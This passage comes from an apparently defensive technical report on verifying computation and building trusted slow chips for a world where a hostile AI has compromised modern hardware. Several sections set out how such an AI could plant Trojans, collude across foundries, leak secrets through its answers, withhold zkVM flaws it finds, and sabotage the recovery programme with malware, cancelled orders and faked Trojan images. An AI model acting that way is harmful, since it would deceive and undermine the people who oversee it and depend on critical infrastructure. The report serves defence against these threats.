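Constant factors make the saving in the middle row much smaller than it looks. If half the gates in the same 20-layer circuit are multiplications, running it takes 163,840 multiplications. According to the paper's cost model, checking it takes about 100,000, 98% of them for reading the inputs and outputs. The saving grows when a circuit has more layers for the same amount of data.

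Wahby and colleagues compared Zebra with a trusted 350 nm chip that does the job directly. They used circuit simulations and a cost model and did not manufacture any chips. Zebra did better when the prover's technology was more than a decade newer than the verifier's and the job involved tens of thousands of operations. On the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform used in signal processing, Zebra roughly matched the trusted chip at 1,024 points and was two to three times better on larger transforms. It was about twice as good at an elliptic-curve calculation used in encryption, provided several hundred ran in parallel. The slow verifier chip used nearly all of Zebra's energy. For an 8,192-point transform, the verifier's calculations took 17,000 microjoules and the prover's took 150.

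A gain of two or three times is small compared with the gain from using a more advanced trusted factory. By the same cube rule, moving the trusted chip from 350 nm to 130 nm would cut its energy use about twentyfold. A defender should probably get the best inspected process available before considering proofs.

The method also suits only some jobs. Comparing two numbers, manipulating single bits or looking something up in memory takes one instruction on a processor but many gates in an arithmetic circuit. Ordinary software does these things constantly, so Zebra would be no use for running a database or a pump controller.

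Zebra's bound assumes that the prover can influence the verifier only through its answers and can't communicate with anything else. Wahby and colleagues suggest that ensuring this might take separate power supplies and shielding. However, the two chips exchange so much data that the design stacks them in one package, which probably makes them harder to isolate. A malicious prover can also withhold its answers, so the machine needs a safe way to stop.

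### The daily hard drive

To check each layer, the verifier needs numbers that summarise how the gates connect. These depend on the random questions, so each run needs a new set, and calculating a set takes about as much work as running the job. Zebra's verifier would save no work if it calculated them itself.

Zebra has a trusted party prepare the sets in advance and share them among thousands of verifiers. At 10,000 runs a second and 10,000 bytes per run, a 10 TB hard drive lasts about a day, and then somebody has to deliver another. The drive doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the verifier decrypts the data and checks it for tampering. This brings a cipher back into the system, since a prover that could read the drive would learn the questions in advance. In return, the verifier gets its description of the job from the drive, so one inspected chip design can check many different jobs.

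In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017), Wahby, Ji and colleagues called the daily delivery "preposterous" and designed a successor, Giraffe, that doesn't need it. Giraffe runs many copies of the same calculation on different data. The copies share the same wiring, so the verifier can prepare one set of numbers for the whole batch. The comparison counts this preparation as part of Giraffe's work.

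Even with that overhead included, Giraffe used less energy than the trusted chip alone once there were about 30 copies, and the overall gain was about three to five times. It could handle around 80 million gates. Its compiler can also pick out the parts of a program worth sending to the prover and leave the rest on the trusted chip, which made it possible to search images for a pattern. Giraffe still needs a wide technology gap and a repetitive job, and its advantage shrinks when manufacturing costs are included along with energy.

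### Proofs for ordinary programs

Since then, cryptocurrency companies have spent heavily on zkVMs, proof systems that can handle almost any program. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. The prover runs a program compiled for RISC-V and records every register and memory value at every step. It then turns the record into a huge set of equations that hold only if each instruction did what RISC-V specifies, and produces a short proof that they all hold. The verifier checks the proof without running the program or seeing the record.

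Proving a computation still takes far more work than running it. Jolt, a zkVM from the venture capital firm a16z, uses just under 100,000 processor cycles to prove each RISC-V cycle, compared with about a million for its rivals, according to a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*. A 32-core computer running Jolt can prove slightly more than a million RISC-V cycles a second. Basilisk, the open 130 nm chip, runs at 62 million cycles a second, so running the program directly on Basilisk would be faster than proving it on the 32-core computer.

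Larger installations are faster. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reports that zkVMs could prove 99% of Ethereum's blocks of transactions in under ten seconds each on their target hardware. A block takes hundreds of millions of RISC-V cycles, so these installations prove tens of millions of cycles a second, which is still only about as fast as Basilisk runs.

So for one user with one job, a zkVM doesn't yet increase the effective computing power of a 130 nm chip. It makes more sense when thousands of people need the same result, because one large computer can prove it once and every small computer can check it. Compiled software is a good example, since compiling a program yourself takes hours on a slow machine and a downloaded copy may contain a Trojan. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes running a small C compiler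 inside a zkVM, so that each compiled file comes with a proof that this compiler made it from particular source code. The method worked on 200 random programs and on files from two widely used encryption libraries, though with a substantial overhead. The proof rules out tampering by the computer that did the compiling, but the compiler's own source could still contain a Trojan.

Even very small processors can check proofs. zkmcu, one developer's project, runs verifiers on a $7 board with a 150 MHz microcontroller. zkmcu's *Benchmarks* reports 112 milliseconds to check a 31 KB proof of a simple calculation on the chip's RISC-V core, and 1.3 to 1.6 seconds to check a different kind of proof that is only 256 bytes long. A more secure version of the first kind takes 1.6 seconds, according to zkmcu's *PQ-Semaphore at 128-bit on a $7 microcontroller* (2026). These proofs covered small test statements,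 and a proof about a whole program would probably take longer to check. The verifiers also need about 100 KB of memory, more than the 64 KiB of on-chip memory that Basilisk can set aside.

### What the newer proofs rest on

*Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) explains that the fastest of these systems are still built around sum-check. They lack Zebra's unconditional guarantee, however, because a zkVM's prover must commit to its record of the program before answering questions about it, and that commitment relies on cryptography. Jolt uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, while other systems use hash functions, which should remain secure.

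Many of the hash-based systems have also relied on unproven mathematical conjectures to justify short proofs, and Kadianakis reports that mathematicians disproved some of these conjectures in 2025. With 100 bits of security, an attacker needs about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to forge a proof. A system advertised at that level might have only 80 bits, which would make forgery about a million times easier. The Ethereum Foundation responded by asking developers to reach 128 bits by the end of 2026 without relying on conjectures. The more secure zkmcu verifier takes a different precaution by using two hash functions, so a forger would have to break both.

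Bugs are a more immediate danger. Wen and colleagues collected 37 known bugs in six leading zkVMs, 28 of which let a dishonest prover forge a proof, and then found 14 new ones. One of the known bugs, in a system called OpenVM, was a missing check on the size of a number. OpenVM stores a 12-bit number in two pieces, so 4,095 becomes 255 + 15 × 256. The second piece should never exceed 15, but a dishonest prover could put 31 there, and the equations would accept 8,191 in place of 4,095.

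The verifier can be faulty too. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* reports that several versions of SP1, another leading zkVM, could accept a proof of an invalid computation. Even a sound proof covers the compiled code, not the source. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) points out that a compiler bug can therefore lead to a valid proof about a program that differs from the one the programmer wrote.

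AI systems are good at finding such flaws. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that their AI auditor found one in an OpenVM library that let a prover forge a key step in some cryptographic checks. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, reports that tools built by AI agents exposed a flaw in the Miden zkVM that would have let thieves forge signatures. The developers fixed the OpenVM bug, but a hostile AI would not report the flaws it found. Formal verification would help, but it is only partly done. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) presents a tool that verified 61 of 127 instructions across several systems.

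A defender facing a capable AI therefore has some reason to prefer Zebra's narrow method to a general zkVM, because it has much less code to get wrong and the proof itself uses no cipher.

### Answers that are easy to check

Some jobs need no proof system because their answers are easy to check. A computer may take years to find the factors of a large number, but multiplying them together confirms the answer at once. The trusted chip can check the solution to a set of equations by substituting it back in, and a delivery timetable by confirming that no driver is in two places at the same time.

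Multiplying two large tables of numbers, called matrices, is a less obvious case. Suppose the fast chip says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much quicker check. The trusted chip picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes three million multiplications, about 330 times fewer. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. This guarantee is unconditional, like Zebra's, but the saving is far greater. Many scientific and engineering calculations consist largely of matrix multiplication, so it is worth looking for a shortcut like this before building anything more general.

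It is harder to check that no answer exists, or that a given answer can't be improved. For many transport and supply problems, the fast chip can provide a second set of numbers proving that no cheaper plan is possible. In other cases it has to write out a full logical proof, which may be very long.

Mathematical proofs written in a computer language such as Lean are an extreme example of work that is much harder to do than to check. Finding a proof may need a data centre, but checking it only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Metamath, an older proof language, almost the only rule is substituting one expression for another, and a complete checker can be a few hundred lines of code. One person could read it in a day, and a slow inspected processor could run it. Lean's checker is larger, but programmers have written independent versions that can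 check the same proofs.

Dahlgren's colleagues had AI agents model part of Miden in Lean, which produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. A hostile AI that supplied such proofs might look for a bug in the checker that lets a false proof through. Running two checkers written by different programmers would make this harder. A small trusted machine may also have too little memory to check a long proof.

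### The same job on chips from different makers

A cruder method works for any program that always gives the same output for the same input. The defender runs it on two chips from different makers and compares the results. This takes twice the hardware, which is very little compared with a zkVM's overhead. The comparator can be simple. Eight exclusive-OR gates, which fit on two small logic chips, can compare two 8-bit numbers, with a little wiring to combine the results.

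If the results differ, a third chip can show which is wrong, as with duplicate circuits in an FPGA. A slow trusted processor can also identify the correct result without rerunning the whole job. It compares hashes of the two chips' memory and registers from halfway through the job. If the hashes match, the chips first disagreed in the second half, and if not, in the first. Halving the remaining steps in this way about 30 times finds the exact step among a billion, and the trusted processor then carries out that one step itself to see which chip was right. This method works as long as one of the two chips behaves correctly.

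All of this fails if both chips give the same wrong answer. Wahby and colleagues rejected the method because there are so few advanced foundries that collusion between them is a real possibility. The Trojans wouldn't need to communicate, since both chips receive the same input and a particular number in it could trigger both at once.

Rival companies would struggle to keep collusion secret, but a single AI could break into all of them. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a given maker's chips contain a Trojan. If unrelated attackers were responsible, the chance that two makers' chips both contain one would be one in a hundred. If one AI had broken into both companies or neither, the chance would still be one in ten, and the second chip would add no protection. Chips with different brands often share a foundry, design software or a licensed processor core, so the AI might need to break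 into only one company.

The defender therefore has to choose chips that the same attacker could not have reached. The clearest way to do this is to pair a new chip with one made before the AI existed, although the pair can then run only as fast as the old chip. A compromise is to let the new chip work at full speed and have the old one repeat a random sample of its jobs. Repeating 1% of them gives a 95% chance of noticing an attacker who falsifies 299 results, but only a 1% chance of noticing one who falsifies a single result. This may be good enough for weather forecasts, but it isn't for the command that opens a dam, where a single false result could cause a flood.

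### Secrets need a different defence

All of these methods check that an answer is correct, but none keeps the data private. The fast chip has to read its input, and a Trojan in the chip could leak that data through a radio signal or small changes in power use while the chip still gives correct answers. Zero-knowledge proofs don't help, because they hide the prover's data from the verifier, and here the prover is the untrusted chip.

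The fast chip can leak secrets even through correct answers. If a delivery problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, the chip can leak ten bits of a secret key through its choice of solution. The defender can reduce this by asking for a particular solution, such as the first in alphabetical order, but then has to check that the chip returned that one. It is simpler to keep passwords, keys and private records on the inspected chip and give the fast one only data that would do no harm if an enemy read it.

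## How much computing power each route restores, and how soon

Slow inspected chips can check a fast chip's work only on certain jobs. For other jobs, the defender depends on the inspected machine's own speed. The machines in this report range from home computers of the 1970s and 1980s to processors about 200,000 times as fast, so a single scale makes them easier to compare.

### A common scale

Clock speed is a poor guide to computing power because some processors do much more in each cycle than others. Engineers instead compare processors by running standard test programs called benchmarks. Dhrystone, a benchmark from 1984, mixes small-number arithmetic, text copying and function calls. Its score is usually given in DMIPS, the number of runs per second divided by 1,757. One DMIPS is roughly the speed of a VAX-11/780, a late-1970s minicomputer that a university department might share.

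Dhrystone is useful for comparisons because people have run it on almost every kind of computer. ibm-1401.info's *Dhrystone speed test* (2015) reproduces a 1986 list in which an Apple IIe, with a version of the 6502 processor, completes 37 runs per second, or 0.021 DMIPS. CoreMark, a newer benchmark from the industry group EEMBC, is harder to game, but it dates from 2009, so the old lists don't include it.

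Some of the machines need a conversion. The core in the Precursor, the FPGA handheld, does about 1.24 DMIPS and 2.35 CoreMark per MHz, so 1.9 CoreMark points are worth about one DMIPS. Sauter and colleagues give neither score for Basilisk, the open 130 nm Linux chip. Chromite's *Benchmarking the Core* gives 2.897 CoreMark per MHz for another 64-bit RISC-V core, and if Basilisk does as well, its score is

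62 MHz × 2.897 / 1.9 ≈ 95 DMIPS

Estimating the speed of the Gigatron, the 34-chip computer made from 7400-series logic, takes more extrapolation. *Lies, Damned Lies and Benchmarks* (2022), a forum thread, reports that an owner's Gigatron took 20.87 seconds to run a prime-number test, about 190 times as long as the 0.11 seconds a Cray-1 supercomputer took. The Cray scored 13,888 runs per second on the Dhrystone benchmark. If the same ratio held there, the Gigatron would manage about 73, twice as many as the Apple. The C74-6502, the fastest of the 7400-series machines, should reach about 0.4 DMIPS, since it does the same work per cycle as a 6502 and runs at 20 times the clock speed.

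The last column uses the three grades of adversary from the first section: transit, design and factory.

| Machine | Speed (DMIPS) | Memory | Unit cost | First delivery | Possible volume after a year | Adversaries resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigatron (7400-series chips) | about 0.04 | 32 kB | $100 | days, from kits | 10,000 for every 20 assemblers | transit and design; factory mostly |
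| Apple IIe (6502) | 0.02 | 64 kB | $200, used | same day | thousands | design and factory, by age; transit if its history is known |
| Precursor (FPGA) | about 124 | 16 MiB | $600 | same day, from stock | 60,000 existing boards, a million loose chips | transit; design and factory partly |
| Basilisk (open 130 nm chip) | about 95 | 114 KiB, plus outside chips | $11–17 in bulk, unpackaged | 3–8 months | over a million | transit and design; factory partly |
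| Baochip-1x (partly open 22 nm chip) | about 430 | 2 MiB | $9.50, on a board | same day, from stock | millions | transit; design and factory partly |
| Pentium 4 PC (commercial 130 nm) | 4,012 | 512 MB | $50, used | same day | hundreds of thousands | design and factory, by age; transit if its history is known |
| Galaxy S24 phone | about 17,500 per core | 8 GB | $800 | – | – | none |

The used prices and the numbers of surviving machines are guesses. The FPGA volume covers boards and chips of many kinds, and the boards older than the AI are protected by their age, as the Apple is. Basilisk's price is based on the assumption that a full production run costs $200,000 to $300,000 and yields 25 wafers. The Baochip's volume holds only if its factory keeps working, and Bunnie Studios expected to have only a few thousand for sale until late 2026. Intel has never published the Pentium 4's layout,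 so the chip isn't inspectable and a defender would be relying on its age.

### What the scores leave out

The choice of compiler can change a score more than the choice of processor. prog.world's *Dhrystone benchmark* lists a 3,066 MHz Pentium 4 at 4,012 DMIPS with compiler optimisation and 434 without it. C64-Wiki's *oscar64* gives Dhrystone times of 1.4, 1.9 and 10.0 for three compilers on the same kind of 6502 machine. A defender who needs a compiler small enough for people to read will probably get little optimisation, so a Pentium 4 running that compiler's output might be no faster than a Baochip running well-optimised code.

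Some compilers also produce suspiciously high Dhrystone scores, which a list kept by Netlib (1993) marks. A processor's configuration affects its score too. *This will be your new favourite CPU for FPGAs* reports 42 CoreMark at 100 MHz for a stripped-down version of the Precursor's core, while the fuller version should get about 235.

Dhrystone ignores most of what makes a modern computer fast. HotHardware's *From 1976 To Today, Dhrystone Benchmarks Reveal How Far CPUs Have Come* explains that it uses one core, no large data and no input or output. In its tests, an Apple M2 narrowly beat a workstation processor with far more cores. *CoreMark*, a page of one hobbyist's results, shows how much a one-core test can miss, since a desktop processor scores 39,082 on one core and 390,614 on all of them. The phone's score in the table is converted from a result on the same page and could easily be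 wrong by a factor of three. The prog.world article reports nearly 50,000 DMIPS on a recent PC core, although phone and PC cores have fairly similar CoreMark scores.

Dhrystone's most serious omission for Basilisk is memory speed. The benchmark fits inside the processor's cache, so Basilisk's score doesn't reflect its slow link to external memory.

### What such speeds have run

Industrial control needs very little computing power. Dave Caroline, an engineer, recalls comparing three processors for an instrument that measured torque, speed and power and updated its output 200 times a second. The best was a 2 MHz 6502, which had 10,000 clock cycles for each update, enough for about 3,000 instructions. The Apple IIe that Kütt and Glaser turned into a warhead inspection device takes 50 microseconds to record each pulse from its detector, so in theory it could record nearly 20,000 a second, far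 more than it would need to track a water level.

Payroll needs storage and a printer more than speed. In the 1960s thousands of companies ran their payrolls on the IBM 1401, which had at most 16,000 characters of memory and could add about 3,200 pairs of eight-digit numbers a second. A 1 MHz 6502 is about six times as fast, adding each pair in about 50 microseconds. The defender would still need a trustworthy way to store the employees' records, and paper tape would be very slow for a large company.

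Telephone exchanges used about one DMIPS for their central work. AT&T's 3B20 computer ran 1,724 Dhrystones a second on the 1986 list, and a duplicated version did the administrative work in the company's 5ESS exchanges, while many smaller processors handled the calls. On the same list, an IBM 3090 mainframe, the kind of machine a large bank used for its accounts, reached about 18 DMIPS. Basilisk is five times as fast by this measure, but the mainframe also had fast connections to rooms full of disks. A bank that moved its accounts to Basilisk would be limited by the lack of those connections long before it was limited by processor speed.

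Basilisk could also run a text messaging service. If a server needs 100,000 instructions to receive a message, look up the recipient, store the text and send it on, Basilisk's 95 million instructions a second could handle 950 messages a second, or 82 million a day. Encrypting the messages would reduce this considerably.

The 8-bit machines are much slower than the rest at cryptographic signing. An 8-bit microcontroller with a built-in multiplier takes roughly 23 million clock cycles to make one signature with Ed25519, a common signing method. A 6502, which has no multiplier, might take a few minutes. A 32-bit processor like the Precursor's needs a few million cycles, so it can sign several times a second.

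A Linux desktop depends mostly on memory. Basilisk's estimated speed is between that of a 66 MHz 486 (35 DMIPS) and a 100 MHz Pentium (122 DMIPS). People ran Linux with windows and a mouse on such machines in the mid-1990s, usually with 8 to 32 MB of memory. Basilisk could do the same with enough external memory, but it couldn't handle today's web browsers. The Pentium 4 could run a full desktop from its own time, including office programs and simple web pages.

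### Language models on old hardware

Hobbyists have run small language models on several old PCs. Most used versions of llama2.c, a 700-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, with models trained to write children's stories. A model's size is its number of parameters, and its speed is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it produces each second.

| Processor | 260,000 parameters | 15 million | 42 million | 110 million |
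|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 2.08 | – | – | – |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 15.32 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 39.31 | 1.03 | – | – |
| Pentium III, 667 MHz | 80.04 | 2.35 | 0.89 | – |
| Pentium M, 1.7 GHz | 331.6 | 11.55 | 4.42 | 1.71 |

The Pentium II's figures come from EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* and the others from Yeo (2025), who ran everything under MS-DOS. The software leaves most of a modern computer's power unused, so Yeo's 2024 desktop ran the 15-million-parameter model at only 15.95 tokens a second, against 11.55 for the 2004 Pentium M laptop.

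Basilisk would probably do about as well as an 83 MHz Pentium, which took nearly 12 minutes to write 191 tokens with the 15-million-parameter model. A larger model is a little more useful. SupraLabs reports that its 50-million-parameter chat model produced 1.3 tokens a second on a 1 GHz Athlon from about 2000, though the machine's owner found the model "somewhat silly and inconsistent".

Models that people would recognise as assistants are much further away. EXO Labs estimated from a partial run that a model with one billion parameters would produce 0.0093 tokens a second on the Pentium II, or one every 108 seconds. An eight-billion-parameter model would be about eight times slower. Willison (2026) describes a chip, built by the startup Taalas for one model of that size, that produces 17,000 tokens a second, about 15 million times the estimated rate on the Pentium II. That model dates from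 2024 and is far weaker than the best current ones. Basilisk couldn't hold the model in memory, and even if it could, reading eight billion one-byte parameters over its memory link would take 65 seconds for every token.

Training is more hopeless. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and newer models have taken more. At one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, Basilisk could do at most 124 million operations a second. A factory starting 10,000 wafers a month could make 84 million such chips in a year, and together they would need

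2 × 10²⁵ / (84 million × 124 million) ≈ 1.9 billion seconds

or about 61 years, even if they never waited for data. At the best efficiency that Sauter and colleagues measured, 18.9 million operations a second per watt, the electricity would come to about 290 terawatt-hours, roughly what Britain uses in a year. So a society that had only these machines could not rebuild its AI systems. By the same arithmetic, a hostile AI could not make much use of the machines either.

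### Days, weeks, months and years

| Time after the decision | What becomes available | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|
| Days | old PCs and home computers, FPGA boards, chips already in stock | proof of age, clean software |
| Weeks | Gigatrons, loose FPGAs on new boards, chips packaged from stored wafers | circuit boards, people who can solder and test |
| 3 to 8 months | new processors from old production lines | masks, factory time, microscopes, memory |
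| 1 to 3 years | faster open designs, then chips from new factories | design engineers, factory equipment |

Much of this work can happen in parallel. While the factory makes the first chips, programmers can write and test the software on FPGAs that hold the same processor core. Laboratories can practise inspecting other 130 nm chips and measure how many planted changes they miss. Circuit board makers can prepare boards, and inspectors can start on unpackaged samples while the assembly plant packages the rest.

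The factory needs a layout before it can start, and producing one requires a trusted design computer. The ETH group's changes to the tools cut the memory needed to synthesize Basilisk to about a fifth, so more old machines can do the job. It still takes more than the 4 GB that a typical Pentium 4 can address, so the defender needs 64-bit computers from about 2010 or later, but only a few, since each layout takes about a day. MLEM, the group's smaller microcontroller, took 6.6 minutes to synthesize and less than an hour to lay out, so its files could go to the mask maker first.

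The masks come next, and the rest of production can't start without them. Masks, wafers and packaging together take about 11 weeks with the factory working at its fastest rate, and would take 13 to 20 weeks at the pace of older factories. Ordinary shuttle customers wait longer.

Organising people also takes time. The shuttle company wafer.space opened its first campaign in October 2025, two months before it was due to hand over any designs. *The MOnSter 6502* puts the time spent on its transistor-by-transistor processor at about eight years so far, including reviews and revisions. Even a simple 7400-series computer takes weeks to build on a breadboard, according to Gigatron, partly because the builder has to collect chips from many places.

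### From wafers to checked processors

To see which step limits production, suppose that a recovery programme receives 250 wafers of Basilisk a month. It has 20 electron microscopes and 50 infrared stations, each running 600 hours a month. With 715 working chips per wafer, the factory supplies

250 × 715 ≈ 179,000 processors a month

The infrared stations photograph every chip through its back. At ten minutes per chip, each station can process 3,600 chips a month, so 50 stations can process 180,000, just enough to keep up. The stations are also the cheapest part of the programme, at roughly $1,000 each if homemade, though a homemade station may need a better lens to show gate outlines at 130 nm.

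An electron microscope takes about 553 hours to photograph one Basilisk at the rate that Puschner and colleagues achieved on a 90 nm chip. The programme can therefore inspect

20 × 600 / 553 ≈ 21 chips a month

In the first month, this is enough to cover all 20 or so copies of the chip on a mask. The inspectors would have a good chance of finding any change to the masks or the layout, except swaps between similar-looking gates and changes to the doping. The programme could then release about 179,000 processors a month.

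The microscopes are much less effective against a factory adversary that alters only some of the chips. A random sample of 21 chips has a 95% chance of including an altered one only if at least 13% of the batch is altered. After a year, the laboratories would have inspected about 250 chips, enough to detect tampering with 1.2% of the year's output, but most of the chips would already be in use. Detecting tampering with 1% of chips in the first month would take 299 samples and about 276 microscopes.

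Smaller chips ease this problem. MLEM covers 5 mm² and takes about 81 hours to inspect, so the same 20 microscopes could check 148 chips a month, enough to detect tampering that affects 2% of a batch. The same wafers would yield about 1.5 million chips. Since the sample size hardly depends on batch size, doubling the number of wafers would double the output without requiring more microscopes.

People have to review what the software flags. Dorschel and colleagues spent two to four hours on this for each of their small test chips. If review time grows in proportion to chip area, 21 Basilisks would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours a month, enough work for four to nine full-time reviewers. That is manageable, but few people have done this work before.

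External memory may be the real limit. Each of the 179,000 processors needs at least one closed HyperRAM chip, and this version of Basilisk has no integrity tree. Its memory controller also can't use DRAM chips salvaged from old PCs. Until someone adds an integrity tree and DRAM support and pays for new masks, the programme would do better to make MLEMs and give Basilisks only jobs that fit in their on-chip memory.

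### An attack on the programme itself

All these estimates assume that the AI leaves the programme alone. A hostile AI that knew of the programme would have good reason to attack it, and might not need a hardware Trojan. It could stop the factory's machines with ordinary malware, as a virus did at TSMC in 2018. It could also cancel orders for photoresist, send the few experts false instructions, or buy up old chips through dealers who don't know the customer's identity.

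False alarms could be just as damaging. The AI could circulate convincing fake pictures of a Trojan in a clean chip, and the programme might throw away months of production. The prepared chip should survive being photographed, so a second laboratory can look at the same spot. People should not act on a picture unless they know which chip it shows and who has kept it.

New 130 nm chips offer the highest volume, but they all depend on one mask set and probably one factory. Old PCs, teaching boards and Gigatrons sit in thousands of places, and an AI can't disable them through a network if they have never been connected to one. A defender should keep them even though new chips are faster to make in bulk. The factory programme should also have a second mask set in another country, and enough paper records to restart without its computers.

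### Preparing in advance

For the first few months, the table supports the view that preparation matters more than the choice of route. Every machine available the same day has already been built. Without preparation, even a rushed 130 nm chip takes about 11 weeks to arrive, while packaging chips from stored wafers takes about three weeks.

Preparation also leaves more time for inspection. The 20 microscopes in the example would need about 14 months to inspect 299 Basilisks, which is far too long in an emergency but acceptable for a government building a stockpile. Chips stored before a hostile AI exists are also safer, because that AI could not have sabotaged them before they were stored, provided that nobody tampers with the store.

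The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Three production runs of a chip the size of Basilisk would yield about 54,000 processors, enough for one per system, for $600,000 to $900,000 before packaging and inspection. Boards, memory, sensors and tested software would cost much more, and people would have to maintain any unused stock and practise with it.

The route still matters because it determines what to store. A warehouse of closed chips would give the defender speed, but if someone broke in, the defender would have no published layout to compare the chips with. With an open design, the defender can store the source, tools, masks and inspected samples together, and order more chips when the first 54,000 run out.
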